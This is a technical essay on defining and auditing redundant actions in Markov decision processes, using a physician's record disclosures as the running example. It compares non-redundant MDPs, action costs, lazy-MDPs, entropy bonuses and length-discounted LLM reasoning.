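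If the physician waits one step instead of sending the record, the result arrives as before and the diagnosis is just as good, so sending the record is redundant. In s2, he sends the record although he could already make the diagnosis. Waiting there would not delay the diagnosis further, so it would serve the purpose at least as well. Making the diagnosis earlier would improve the outcome, so sending the record is redundant by either comparison.

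The model's stop action cannot stand in for a temporary wait, because stopping is permanent.

Replacing an action means comparing it with another action available in the same state. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a strategy by trial and error, has a different use of "redundant" that also relies on this comparison. In *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) treat actions as redundant when they lead to the same next state or, where chance is involved, to similar distributions over next states. They study how this redundancy affects exploration. If two of three actions lead to one state and the third leads to another, a program that chooses among the actions at random visits the first state two-thirds of the time, rather than the half that would balance the two states.

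An action is redundant in this sense when another action leads to the same next state, even if the agent has to take one of the two. If both specialists would take the patient to the same next state, sending the record to one is redundant with sending it to the other, but the physician still has to choose one. The relation is also symmetrical. In s6, sending and stopping both lead back to s6, so each is as redundant as the other. We can call sending the superfluous action only if we treat doing nothing as the default.

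## The non-redundant Markov decision process and the cases it misses

Tschantz and colleagues make doing nothing the default by adding a second requirement to optimality. An agent must not keep acting if another optimal strategy would have done the same things up to that point and then stopped. They call an MDP with the stop action and this added requirement a non-redundant Markov decision process, or NMDP.

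### Comparing strategies by when they stop

The 2012 version of the definition has four steps:

1. Fix how chance resolves. A contingency is a rule that gives the next state for every state, action and position in the sequence, choosing only among states with a positive probability. Given a contingency and a starting state, a strategy produces a single endless sequence of states and actions, known as an execution.
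2. Cut each execution just before its first stop. What remains is the active part. If the agent never stops, the whole execution is active.
3. Compare strategies in pairs. Strategy σ′ is leaner than σ if, for every contingency and starting state, its active part is either the same as σ's or a prefix of it, meaning the same sequence broken off earlier. In at least one case it must be shorter.
4. Keep every optimal strategy that has no leaner optimal rival.

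We call σ′ "leaner" than σ when the paper writes σ′ ≺ σ. Step 1 prevents us from comparing one strategy's good luck with another's bad luck. For example, a physician whose X-ray is unclear has more to do than one whose X-ray is clear, but the extra work is not necessarily wasteful.

The physician's efficient and trailing strategies produce these actions from s1:

| Contingency | Efficient, up to the first stop | Trailing |
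|---|---|---|
| X-ray is enough | take, diagnose | take, diagnose, send, send, … |
| X-ray is not enough, test works | take, send, diagnose | take, send, diagnose, send, send, … |
| X-ray is not enough, test fails | take, send | take, send, send, send, … |

In each row, the efficient sequence is a prefix of the trailing one, and the same holds from every other starting state, so the efficient strategy is leaner. Since both strategies are optimal, step 4 removes the trailing one.

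The leaner strategy used for comparison must also be optimal. A physician who stops immediately in every state has the leanest strategy, but its value from s1 is 0, while the optimal value is 10.50, so it does not make any other strategy redundant.

The ordering does not rank the efficient strategy against the delaying one, in which the physician sends the record before making a diagnosis he could already make. When the X-ray is enough, the two sequences are "take, diagnose" and "take, send, diagnose", and neither is a prefix of the other. Discounting excludes the delaying strategy instead. The ordering can only remove actions from the end of a plan, so the definition relies on discounting to remove redundant actions that come earlier.

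### A test for each state

Applying the definition directly would mean comparing endless executions under infinitely many contingencies. Lemma 3 of the 2012 paper gives a much easier test. An optimal strategy σ is non-redundant exactly when

Q*(s, σ(s)) > 0

in every state s where σ does not stop.

To show that the condition is sufficient, suppose that σ satisfies it but some optimal strategy τ is leaner than σ. Under some contingency, both strategies take the same actions until they reach a state s where τ stops and σ takes an action a. The return from τ after it stops is 0, so V*(s) = 0 because τ is optimal. But σ is also optimal, so Q*(s, a) = V*(s) = 0, which contradicts the condition.

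To see why it is necessary, suppose that σ takes an action other than stop in s and that the action's Q* is not above 0. Its Q* cannot be below 0, because σ is optimal and stopping would give 0, so V*(s) is 0. A strategy that stops in s but otherwise matches σ has the same value everywhere and is therefore also optimal. It is leaner than σ, because it matches σ until the agent reaches s and then stops where σ continues.

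The same replacement proves that a non-redundant optimal strategy always exists. If we take any optimal strategy and replace its action with stop in every state where that action has a Q* of 0, the value does not change and the new strategy passes the test.

Tschantz and colleagues gave a different proof in 2011. A sequence of ever leaner strategies can never repeat a strategy, so with finitely many strategies it must end, and no strategy is leaner than the last one. In 2012 they preferred the replacement proof because they could extend it to models with infinitely many states.

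For the physician, V* is positive in s1 to s5 and 0 in s6. The test therefore requires him to stop in s6, but in the other states it requires nothing beyond ordinary optimality.

The consequences and counterexamples in the rest of this section are original derivations from these definitions, apart from those credited to a source.

Under an optimal strategy, the Q* of the chosen action equals V*, so whether an optimal action passes the test depends only on the state. Lemma 3 therefore amounts to following any optimal strategy and stopping wherever V* is 0. In a state where V* is positive, every optimal action passes, even a pointless one.

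The test also needs exact values. Tschantz and colleagues point out that a program that only approximates V*, as their own audit program does, can never confirm that a trailing action is worth exactly 0. Its upper bound for sending in s6 always stays a little above 0. But if no reward is negative, as in the physician's model, V*(s) is 0 exactly when no chain of possible transitions leads from s to an action with a positive reward. A program can check that by searching the model, without computing any values.

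### Needless actions during a wait

Return to the physician whose practice needs one more step to produce its result. In this state, w, he can wait or send the same record again. Both actions earn 0 and lead to state d, where a diagnosis earns 12 and ends the case. With γ = 0.9,

Q*(w, wait) = Q*(w, send) = γ · 12 = 10.8

Both actions are optimal and pass the test. The ordering does not rank one above the other either, because "wait, diagnose" and "send, diagnose" have the same length and neither is a prefix of the other. The second sending is a slack-time action that discloses the patient's record for no medical reason, but the NMDP classifies it as treatment.

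A longer wait gives the physician more opportunities to send needlessly. If the analysis takes ten steps, and the model has a state for each number of steps remaining, he can choose between waiting and sending ten times. All 1,024 combinations of choices are worth 4.18 at the start and pass the test, but only one avoids needless sending. Waiting and sending also have equal value when the length of the wait is uncertain. If the result arrives with probability ½ at each step, both are worth 9.82.

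Replacing the second sending with a wait would show that the sending is redundant, but the NMDP does not include this comparison. The only idle action it treats specially is stop, which would leave the physician in w without a result.

This can also lead to a worse error, in which an auditor assumes that stop already covers doing nothing and leaves "wait" out of the model. Sending would then be the only way to get from w to d, so the needless disclosure would be the only optimal action. A physician who waited for the result would appear to have done something wrong.

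Optimality rules out redundant actions during slack time if the agent has something useful to do instead. Tschantz and colleagues built a larger model of a physician with access to a regional store of medical records. When no patient is present, he can read a stored record or study. Neither earns an immediate reward, but reading improves his treatment of one patient, if that patient comes soon, and studying improves his treatment of all patients.

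In most of the runs, a patient arrived at the next step with probability 0.97, but any given patient in the store arrived with probability 0.01 or less. At 0.01, reading a patient's record was better than studying only if it improved treatment about 97 times as much as studying did. Reading a record that was unlikely to be useful therefore meant giving up more useful study, so ordinary optimality excluded it. If the model had omitted studying and every other useful activity, pointless reading could have tied with doing nothing.

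A small cost for each action other than waiting would also break the tie in w, but it would mean changing the reward function.

### The choice of zero

Lemma 3 compares Q* with 0 because stopping is worth 0, which is a convention about how to write down rewards. Suppose an auditor scores actions on a scale where 1 means "no help to treatment", and gives stopping a score of 1 as well. Every reward in the physician's model then rises by 1 and, with γ = 0.9, the value of every strategy rises by 10. The differences between strategies stay the same, so the same strategies are optimal. But sending in s6 now has a Q* of 10, so comparing Q* with 0 no longer detects it.

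The definition still holds after this change. The ordering compares actions and ignores rewards, so the efficient strategy is still leaner than the trailing one. Only the shortcut fails, because its proof relies on stopping earning 0. A stable version of the test requires continuing to be worth strictly more than stopping for good wherever the agent does not stop. The proof of Lemma 3 then works with the value of stopping in place of 0.

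The auditor must change the reward for stopping along with the other rewards. If every action except stop earned an extra 1, a physician in s6 could collect 10 by sending forever and nothing by stopping, so the optimal physician would never stop.

Adding a constant is a special case of a more general change, potential-based reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied it as a way to guide a learning program with extra rewards without changing which strategies are optimal. The modeler assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state. A move from s to s′ then earns an additional

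γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an execution s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted extras are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. The γΦ(s₁) added in the first step is subtracted in the second, and later terms cancel in the same way, which leaves −Φ(s₀). This sum depends only on where the agent starts, so it changes every strategy's total by the same amount. With γ = 0.9, a potential of −10 in every state adds 1 to every reward, as in the auditor's rescaled model.

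Shaping can change which actions are costless. Suppose the modeler uses V* itself as the potential. The expected reward for an action a in state s becomes

r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V*(s′) − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

Every optimal action now earns 0 on average, and every other action earns a negative amount equal to its shortfall. Making the diagnosis in s2 is now costless. Sending the record from s2 used to be costless but now earns −1.2, the same amount that a step of delay loses there in the original model.

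The three versions of the physician's model compare as follows:

| | Original rewards | 1 added to every reward | Shaped with Φ = V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for diagnosing in s2 | 12 | 13 | 0 |
| Q* of diagnosing in s2 | 12 | 22 | 0 |
| Value of stopping for good in s2 | 0 | 10 | −12 |
| Reward for sending in s6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Q* of sending in s6 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Value of stopping for good in s6 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

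In the shaped model, a test for values above 0 would reject every action that an optimal physician takes, including the diagnosis. In all three versions, the advantage of continuing over stopping is 12 for the diagnosis in s2 and 0 for sending in s6, so an auditor who uses this advantage gets the same answer whichever version the modeler chose. An action's immediate reward is a poor guide to whether the action is redundant.

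In their later paper *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (2013), Tschantz, Datta and Wing call an action redundant if it is "no better than stopping", which is close to the stable version. They apply this definition to agents that cannot observe the state directly and have to plan with probabilities over the possible states.

Their example is an advertising network choosing an ad for a visitor of unknown gender. The ad that suits the visitor's gender gives a reward of 9, the one that suits the other gender gives 3, and a neutral one gives 7. The network can look up the gender first, which gives 0 and delays the ad by a step. If the database is certain to contain the answer, looking it up is worth 0.9 · 9 = 8.1. This is more than the 7 from the neutral ad, so the lookup is costless but not redundant. After the network has shown the ad, no reward is left, and another lookup would be no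 better than stopping.

Tschantz and colleagues still set the value of stopping at 0, so their test also assumes that the modeler has chosen the right zero point for rewards. They write this value as Q*(s, stop), but they need the value of stopping forever. Q* assumes that the agent acts optimally after the first step, so Q*(s, stop) is γ · V*(s). This difference does not change the test's result for an optimal action, because V*(s) is greater than γ · V*(s) exactly when V*(s) is above 0.

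### Prefixes and subsequences

In 2011, Tschantz and colleagues used a broader definition of a shorter execution. The active part of the leaner strategy could be any subsequence of the other's, formed by deleting items from anywhere in the sequence. The 2012 definition allows deletions only at the end.

The two versions differ on some actions in the middle of a plan. Suppose a physician can diagnose now, which earns 12, or first spend a step enhancing the image. Enhancing earns 0 but raises the reward for the diagnosis to 12/γ, or 13.33 when γ is 0.9. Enhancing first is worth 0.9 · 13.33 = 12, so the two plans tie.

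Deleting the enhancement and the state it leads to turns the longer sequence into the shorter one. Enhancing the image is therefore redundant under the 2011 definition, because diagnosing immediately is a shorter optimal strategy. Since neither plan is a prefix of the other, both are acceptable under the 2012 definition.

The 2011 verdict is defensible if the discounted total measures how well the physician serves the purpose, because the better diagnosis then exactly offsets the delay and removing the enhancement loses nothing. But the enhancement did improve the diagnosis, which was the physician's reason for it. The verdict is also very sensitive to the discount factor. If the improved diagnosis still earns 13.33 but γ is 0.91, enhancing first is worth 12.13 and becomes the only optimal choice. A tiny change in γ can therefore make the definition require an action it had prohibited. Nothing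 about treatment determines γ that precisely, so the 2012 definition is safer for an auditor, since it accepts both plans when they tie.

The example also exposes a gap in the 2011 paper. Its test for auditors rejects an action if Q* is 0 or less, and otherwise checks only whether the recorded actions are optimal. Enhancing the image has a Q* of 12 and passes, although the paper's own definition rules it out. The proof that the test matches the definition assumes the two executions are identical until one agent stops. This is true of prefixes but not of all subsequences, so the 2012 change to prefixes closed the gap.

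The two papers also number chance events differently. In the 2011 paper, a contingency gives the result of taking an action in a given state for the first time, the second time and so on. The 2012 full version instead counts the agent's actions from the start of the execution. Suppose two plans reach s1 after different numbers of steps, and each physician then takes an X-ray. Both get the same result under the 2011 numbering, because each X-ray is the first from s1, but under the 2012 numbering one might be clear and the other unclear. The difference would matter for comparing subsequences but not prefixes, because with prefixes the two agents take the same actions at the same steps until one of them stops.

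### Stopping for good

The proof of Lemma 3 takes the value of a strategy that stops in s to be 0, which relies on stopping being permanent.

The rule of one action per state, which makes the resending permanent, also excludes some ordinary behavior. A physician might resend the finished record once and then stop. No strategy in the six-state model describes this, because he would take two different actions in s6. The model can only represent a physician who resends the record forever or never. To represent a single resend, the auditor would have to add a state showing that he had already resent the record.

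Allowing stop only in states where a person could really stop may complicate the definition more than Tschantz and colleagues suggest. Suppose the hospital requires the physician to close the patient's file before he stops, and closing it earns 0 for treatment. The efficient sequence now ends in "diagnose, close", while the trailing one continues with "diagnose, send, send, …". The efficient sequence is no longer a prefix or even a subsequence of the trailing one, which never includes "close". Endless sending therefore passes under both the 2011 and 2012 orderings.

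If the physician sends the record once more and then closes the file, the two versions disagree again. "Diagnose, close" is a subsequence of "diagnose, send, close" but not a prefix, so this time the 2011 version counts the needless disclosure as redundant and the 2012 version does not. A test that requires Q* above 0 would reject both physicians, but it would also reject closing the file, which is compulsory and has a Q* of 0.

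Irrevocability causes a different problem when the world can change without the agent. In the six-state model, nothing can happen after the case ends, so the physician loses nothing by stopping. Suppose instead that at each step in s6 the patient has a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning with a new injury, which restarts the case in s1. The patient can return whether the physician waits or sends the old record, but not after he has stopped, because stop freezes the state. With γ = 0.9, s6 is now worth about 0.09 instead of 0.

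Stopping is no longer optimal because it gives up the chance to treat the patient again. Waiting and sending both have a Q* of about 0.09, so both pass. The physician can send the old record at every step until the patient returns, and the NMDP will accept each sending as treatment. If the auditor had rounded the chance of a return visit down to 0, the NMDP would have rejected the same actions.

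## Other ways to exclude costless actions

In the non-redundant MDP, a physician can resend a record while he waits for a result and still act optimally, because sending and waiting lead to the same diagnosis at the same step. A small penalty for each action would break that tie, but it would also change what the agent maximises. Other remedies from planning and machine learning have side effects too. The calculations for the physician and the counterexamples in this section are original unless a source is named.

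### A small cost for each action

Suppose that every action except waiting and stopping costs c, which the modeler subtracts from the action's reward. With γ = 0.9, this changes three cases that ended in ties before:

- **After the case has ended:** sending the record forever is worth −c/(1 − γ), or −10c, while stopping is still worth 0.
- **During a wait for the result:** each needless sending lowers the value. If the wait lasts ten steps, only one of the 1,024 combinations of sending and waiting remains optimal, and it contains no sending.
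- **When the patient might return:** waiting keeps open the chance of treating him again and costs nothing, so sending the old record is worse than waiting.

But useful actions cost c as well. In s4, where the X-ray alone is not enough, the physician pays c to send the record and pays c again for the diagnosis if the outside test works. Sending is therefore worth

−c + 0.8γ · (12 − c) = 9.6γ − (1 + 0.8γ) · c

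This is positive only if c is below 9.6γ/(1 + 0.8γ), which is about 5.02 when γ is 0.9. With a cost of 5.2, the optimal physician would X-ray every patient, diagnose the nine in ten whose X-ray is enough and abandon the tenth. An auditor using that cost would conclude that the tenth patient's record was sent for some reason other than treatment. If the cost were above about 5.37, the physician would not take the X-ray at all.

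In a model with finitely many states and actions, a small enough cost c can break ties between optimal strategies without making a worse strategy optimal. A strategy that incurs this cost at every step loses c/(1 − γ) in total, so the cost cannot lower any strategy's value by more than that. Let δ be the smallest amount by which any non-optimal strategy falls short of the optimal value, over all the states where it falls short. Since there are finitely many strategies and states, δ is positive. If c is below (1 − γ) · δ, the cost lowers an optimal strategy's value by less than δ, so that strategy still beats every strategy that was worse before.

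For the physician, δ is 0.78, which is what he loses in s1 by planning to neglect the tenth patient. Any cost below 0.078 is therefore safe. This is far below the true threshold of 5.02 because the bound allows for a strategy that incurs the cost at every step.

The guarantee can fail in a model with infinitely many states. Suppose the firm's first mailing earns 1 and each later mailing earns half as much as the one before. If mailing is free, the firm should keep mailing forever, but if each mailing costs 0.001, it should stop after ten, because the eleventh would earn slightly less than it costs. A smaller cost would only make the firm stop later.

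### Fewer actions and redundant actions

A plan can contain more actions than another without containing a redundant one. Suppose that a physician needs a bone-density reading and has two ways to get it:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside plan | send the record to a laboratory | wait | diagnose |
| In-house plan | measure the bone | calculate the density | diagnose |

Both plans earn 12 at the third step and are worth 9.72. The in-house physician needs both his first two actions, since replacing either with a wait would delay the diagnosis.

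If each action has a cost c, the outside plan incurs a cost of c before the diagnosis and the in-house plan incurs c + 0.9c. The outside plan is then the only optimal one, however small c is, so an auditor would have to conclude that the physician who measured the bone himself was not doing it for treatment. In this example, adding the cost also makes the plan that discloses the patient's record the optimal one.

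The auditor could penalize only disclosures, which would reverse the verdict and exclude the outside plan. That might suit a rule to minimize disclosures. But a physician who sends a record to a laboratory for a reading does so for treatment, even if he could have managed without the laboratory.

Discounting also favors delaying costly actions. Suppose the physician can complete a required form in either step of a two-step wait. Completing it in the first step costs c, and completing it in the second costs 0.9c in present terms. The optimal physician waits until the second step, and one who completes the form immediately fails the test.

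### Ranking value above effort

A modeler can avoid choosing an action cost by having the agent first maximise value and then, among the optimal strategies, minimise the expected number of actions, not counting waits and stops. One way to calculate this is to find V*, remove every action whose Q* is below it, and count the actions in the remaining strategies.

The physician's delaying strategy fails at the first stage because its value is lower. His efficient strategy takes 2.08 actions on average from s1: one X-ray, a diagnosis for 98% of patients and a send action for 10%. The trailing strategy takes infinitely many actions, so it fails at the second stage.

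The value doesn't include action costs, so sending from s4 is always worthwhile. The action count isn't discounted either, so a physician may complete the form in either step. But the in-house plan still ranks below the outside plan because it takes three actions instead of two.

Counting actions may not help when the purpose is open-ended. A firm that should market forever takes infinitely many actions under every optimal strategy, whether or not it adds needless ones while it waits for customers to reply. The modeler could discount later actions in the count, but this would bring back the bias towards late actions.

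The ranking is also very sensitive to small differences in value. If resending the record during a wait improved the diagnosis by a millionth, the ranking would require it, but a cost of 0.01 would exclude it. An auditor whose estimates contain small errors may therefore prefer an explicit cost, as long as it is small compared with the benefits of real treatment.

### Models that end at a goal

Another approach drops the discount factor and minimizes the total cost of reaching a goal. *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, 1991) studies a version in which the agent chooses a probability distribution over the next nodes at each node in a network, and tries to reach a destination at the lowest expected cost.

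Kolobov (2013), in *Scalable Methods and Expressive Models for Planning Under Uncertainty*, gives a simple set of conditions for such a model:

- Every action outside the goal has a cost above 0.
- The agent cannot leave the goal, and staying there costs nothing.
- At least one strategy is certain to reach the goal eventually from every state.

A strategy that might never reach the goal then has infinite expected cost from some state, so every optimal strategy reaches the goal. Unnecessary steps along the way add to the cost.

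Once the agent reaches the goal, though, the model lets it take any action at zero cost and stay there. This is the physician's situation in s6. A planner can ignore what happens after the goal, but an auditor who finds a record of later send actions cannot. The auditor has to add a rule that no action after the goal is for the purpose, because this does not follow from the costs.

These models do not automatically exclude slack-time actions either. Waiting must cost something because it is an action taken outside the goal state, so if sending costs the same, the two are still tied.

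Kolobov also describes a broader definition that allows costs of 0 or less, and explains how to rewrite any discounted MDP to fit it. In the rewritten MDP, the process jumps to the goal with probability 1 − γ at every step, whatever the agent does. If we rewrite the physician's model this way, sending and stopping in s6 both cost nothing until the jump occurs, so the trailing strategy is still optimal. Adding a goal removes the tie only if needless actions also cost something.

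If diagnosis is the goal, the physician's model violates the condition that some strategy is certain to succeed, because 2% of patients never receive a diagnosis. One of the two ways Kolobov considers to handle such dead ends is a finite penalty. Suppose each action costs 1 and failing to diagnose costs D. Sending from s4 then costs 1 + 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · D on average, while giving up immediately costs D. Sending is better only if D is above 2.25, so the modeler again has to choose a number.

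The other way treats a dead end as infinitely costly. Every strategy for the physician then has an infinite expected cost, so expected cost cannot rank them. Kolobov's solution is to maximise the probability of reaching the goal first, and then minimise the expected cost of getting there. The physician's three strategies are equally likely to succeed, but the delaying one takes more actions to reach a diagnosis, so this criterion excludes it. The criterion cannot exclude the trailing one, because it does not count actions taken after a diagnosis or in cases that never reach one.

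### Loops that cost nothing

Sometimes a modeler has good reason to set costs to 0. Kolobov's example is shutting down a nuclear reactor, where the costs of individual actions are hard to estimate and the operator mainly wants to maximise the chance of a successful shutdown. Inserting the control rods and raising them again is then a zero-cost loop.

Free loops can prevent an agent from ever reaching its goal. Part of another example from Kolobov has two states, and an agent in either one can move to the other at no cost or leave for the goal at a cost of 1. Only strategies that are certain to reach the goal count as solutions, so each state is worth −1. Leaving is worth −1, and so is moving, because it costs 0 and leads to a state worth −1. Both actions therefore look optimal, but an agent that always chooses to move will go back and forth between the two states forever.

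Kolobov's algorithm merges the states of such a loop into one and discards loops from which the goal can't be reached. When no loops are left, it builds a strategy backwards from the goal, giving each state it adds a best action that has some chance of leading to a state already added. This prevents endless circling, but the strategy can still include a finite detour. In the undiscounted version of the physician's model, the algorithm could add s3 before s2 and then assign sending to s2, which produces the delaying strategy.

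Programs that search for the lowest-cost sequence of actions also have to handle ties. The standard search algorithm, A*, extends the partial plan with the lowest sum of the cost so far and the estimated remaining cost. A costless action adds nothing to the cost so far, so if it also leaves the estimate unchanged, the longer partial plan ties with the shorter one.

*Solving Flood-It Puzzles* (2026), which applies A* to a puzzle game, summarises experiments by Asai and Fukunaga (2017) on tie-breaking in general. Ties are usually broken by choosing the partial plan with the lowest estimated remaining cost. When those estimates were also tied, extending the newest partial plan worked better than extending the oldest. Extending the newest without using the estimate worked nearly as well as using the estimate and then extending the oldest. However, a newest-first rule does not favour plans with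 fewer free actions, and may even lead A* to add one free action after another. A* guarantees a plan with the lowest total cost if its estimates are never too high, but free actions do not affect that total.

### Charging for departures from a default

Penalizing every action except waiting makes waiting the default. *Lazy-MDPs* (Jacq, Ferret et al., 2022) allows any policy as the default. It extends an ordinary MDP with a default policy, a "lazy" action that follows that policy, and a penalty η for every other action. An agent that never takes the lazy action incurs a total discounted penalty of η/(1 − γ).

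To decide when the agent should take control, they define the lazy-gap in a state s as

G(s) = (highest Q(s, a) of any ordinary action a) − (average Q(s, a) when the default chooses a)

The optimal agent takes control exactly when the gap in Q exceeds η, where Q includes future penalties. If η is at least as large as the biggest gap under the default strategy, the agent never takes control.

The lazy-MDP gives the same results as the action cost when waiting is the default. The physician sends the record from s4 if η is below 5.02. Under the policy of always waiting, the largest gap is 12, in the states where a diagnosis is available, so he never acts if η is 12 or more.

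An auditor could also use the gap without adding a penalty. With waiting as the default and Q* from the original model, the gap is the cost of one idle step, which is positive in s1 to s5 and 0 in s6. It is also 0 while the physician is waiting for the practice's result. The auditor could reject any action other than waiting or stopping when the gap is 0. This rule excludes both trailing and slack-time actions, and it accepts both ways of getting the bone-density reading, because each action in either plan has a positive gap. But it would wrongly reject the physician who completes the form in the first step of a two-step wait, because leaving the form until the second step loses nothing.

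Jacq and colleagues wanted to identify the states in which an agent's choices matter. In one test, an agent had to cross three rivers by bridge. Falling in gave a reward of −100, and reaching the goal gave a reward of 1. The default policy was optimal everywhere except on the bridges, where it moved at random, and the agent took control only there.

They also trained agents on Atari video games with a default that chose actions at random. In Bowling, the agent took control to aim the ball and let the default act while the ball rolled, when actions had no effect. In Gravitar, the agents reached almost the full score of a standard learning program while taking control less than 10% of the time. In Zaxxon, they reached 80% of that score while taking control less than 30% of the time. These figures are averages over only three training runs.

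The Bowling result warns auditors that a poorly chosen default can lead to costless actions. While the ball rolls, random button presses are costless, and the lazy agent makes them because keeping still would incur a penalty of η. Suppose the physician's default were to send or wait with equal probability. In s6, the optimal physician would follow the default and send the record about half the time, because deliberately not sending it would incur the same penalty.

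### Rewarding randomness

Entropy regularisation, a common technique in reinforcement learning, goes further and rewards random choice in every state. Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. It is 0 when the agent is certain to take one action and about 0.69 when it chooses between two actions by a fair coin toss. The modeler adds τ times the entropy to the reward at each step, where τ is a positive number. The agent then chooses each action with a probability proportional to

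exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

where Q includes future entropy bonuses. A smaller τ makes clearly worse actions rarer, but actions with equal Q are equally likely whatever τ is.

If a physician's only options while a result is pending are to wait or resend the record, he will therefore resend it half the time. Over ten steps, he resends it five times on average, and the chance that he never does is 1 in 1,024.

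In s6, the result depends on how the model represents stopping. If both sending and stopping return him to s6, he sends at half of all steps forever, since stopping is permanent only for an agent that always makes the same choice in the same state. Suppose instead that stopping takes him to a separate state in which he has no more choices. Sending now has an advantage, because it keeps him in a state where he can earn more entropy bonuses. If v is the value of s6 divided by τ, then

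v = ln(1 + exp(γ · v))

With γ = 0.9, v is about 1.80. He sends with probability 0.84 at each step, so he sends about five times on average before stopping. Reducing τ does not help, because the entropy bonus is the only reward left in s6 and sending and stopping are otherwise equally good.

Randomness can still be useful while an agent is learning. Jacq and colleagues tested this in a maze where the agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure, with an apple worth a small reward nearby. Without a penalty, the agent learned only to collect the apple. With a random default and a penalty of η = 0.03, it kept exploring and eventually learned to reach the treasure. With η = 0.05, it never took control.

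The methods treat the physician's costless actions as follows:

| Method | Sending after the case has ended | Sending during a wait | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost for each action except waiting and stopping | excluded | excluded | can exclude useful actions and equally good plans |
| Highest value, then fewest actions | excluded | excluded | excludes equally good plans with more actions |
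| Shortest path, same cost for every action | free | free | needs a goal that the agent can be sure to reach |
| Lazy-MDP, default of waiting | excluded | excluded | same as the action cost |
| Lazy-MDP, default of sending half the time | happens half the time | happens half the time | penalises deliberate waiting |
| Entropy bonus | rewarded | as likely as waiting | makes worse actions possible too |

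### Discounting the reasoning of language models

Ayoub and colleagues combine several of these ideas when training language models with a reward given at the end of each response. In practice, they discount the reward only for the length of the reasoning, and they also penalise the model for departing too far from a recent version of itself. Without this penalty, the model could learn to stop early and forget how to reason.

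The reward for a whole response is

γ^K · (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + (reward for formatting)

where K is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the reasoning. The final answer and the formatting do not count towards K. When Ayoub and colleagues discounted the entire response instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell by about 0.5% to 1%. The models sometimes left out required formatting tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

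Discounting therefore does not penalise extra words between the end of the reasoning and the end of the response. A model that pads its final answer receives the same reward as one that does not, provided that it stays within the length limit and keeps to the format.

They trained four models with and without discounting. The two smaller ones gave these results, averaged over three training runs:

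| Problems | Model | Accuracy without → with discounting | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.06% → 91.07% | 218 → 170 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 80.87% → 81.07% | 125 → 109 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5 7B | 64.80% → 64.55% | 491 → 385 |
| MATH | Llama 3 8B | 24.48% → 24.75% | 328 → 258 |

On four other mathematics tests, responses from the two larger models, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 14B, became 14% to 43% shorter. Accuracy rose in six of the eight comparisons and fell by up to 1.2 percentage points in the other two.

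The choice of discount factor partly explains why accuracy held up. Ayoub and colleagues tried several values, kept those that at least matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training, and reported the one with the shortest responses. In a separate experiment, stronger discounting shortened responses further but could reduce accuracy. They also adjusted the number of responses per problem where necessary, so that the discounted models did not train on less text than the undiscounted one.

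They describe a small cost per step as equivalent to discounting in this setting, but the two treat wrong answers differently. A wrong answer earns 0 for correctness, and discounting leaves that at 0 however long the reasoning was. A cost per token would make a long wrong answer worse than a short one. Similarly, once the physician's outside test has failed, discounting does not discourage him from sending the record again, but a cost for each sending does.

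## Auditing a record of actions against a stated purpose

Action costs, rankings and defaults change what an agent plans to do, but an auditor can rarely use them because the physician has already acted. The auditor has a record of the physician's actions, a model of the hospital and the physician's claim that the actions were for treatment. In 2012 Tschantz and colleagues used the non-redundant MDP to build a test of such claims. Unless a source is named, the calculations below are original, including those that show faults in some published examples.

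### What a record can rule out

To run the test, the auditor imagines a planner whose only purpose is p. The auditor works out every sequence of states and actions that this planner could produce by following a non-redundant optimal strategy, whatever the chance outcomes, and checks whether the actual record is among them.

If the recorded actions are not among those that planning for p could produce, the physician was not planning only for p. If they are, the auditor still hasn't proved that he was, because a planner with a different purpose might have done the same things. Tschantz and colleagues consider compliance practically impossible to prove, but they don't think this matters much, because a physician who passes the audit is at least doing what an honest one would do, even if his reasons are bad.

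Real logs are often incomplete, so several sequences may fit one log. The auditor can report a breach only if all of them fail. Suppose the log lists "take an X-ray, send the record, diagnose" but not whether the X-ray was enough for a diagnosis. The physician may have sent the record needlessly from s2, or he may have needed outside help in s4. The second sequence is proper treatment, so the audit is inconclusive. The auditor needs the clinical facts as well as the access log to catch a needless referral.

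### The three checks

Nobody has to list all the acceptable sequences, since there may be infinitely many. The 2012 algorithm takes a complete record and checks it one step at a time:

1. **Possible:** every state and action is in the model, each state can follow from the previous one, and the physician takes the same action whenever he returns to the same state.
2. **Optimal:** each action's Q* equals V* for its state.
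3. **Non-redundant:** each action other than stop has a Q* above 0, as Lemma 3 requires.

A record that fails any check could not have come from the imaginary planner. With γ = 0.9 and treatment as the purpose, five records give these results:

| Record | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| take, diagnose, stop | passes | every action is optimal and useful |
| take, send from s4, diagnose, stop | passes | sending from s4 is worth 8.64, the most available there |
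| take, send from s2, diagnose, stop | fails check 2 | sending is worth 10.8 and diagnosing 12 |
| take, diagnose, send, send, send | fails check 3 | sending from s6 is optimal but worth 0 |
| take, diagnose, send, stop | fails check 1 | two different actions in s6 |

The fourth record is the endless sender, seen partway through. He passes the first two checks, and only the third rejects him.

The auditor can't tell from the rejection why the physician sent the record. He may have been gossiping, or he may have forgotten that he had already sent it. Sending from s6 also fails the test for profit, because in Tschantz and colleagues' model the physician is paid only for sending from s2 or s4.

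The last record fails for a less satisfactory reason. A physician who resends once and then stops breaks the rule of one action per state. The first check, which enforces this rule, does not use the reward function, so the record fails for every purpose. The same check would reject the owner of the vending machine if she kept it for three periods and then sold it for 10, although that plan earns as much as any other.

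An auditor can drop the one-action rule without accepting worse plans. In a discounted MDP, a plan that always takes an action with the highest Q* is optimal, even if it takes different actions on different visits to the same state. Without the rule, the vending machine owner passes, and the third check rejects the single resend for the right reason.

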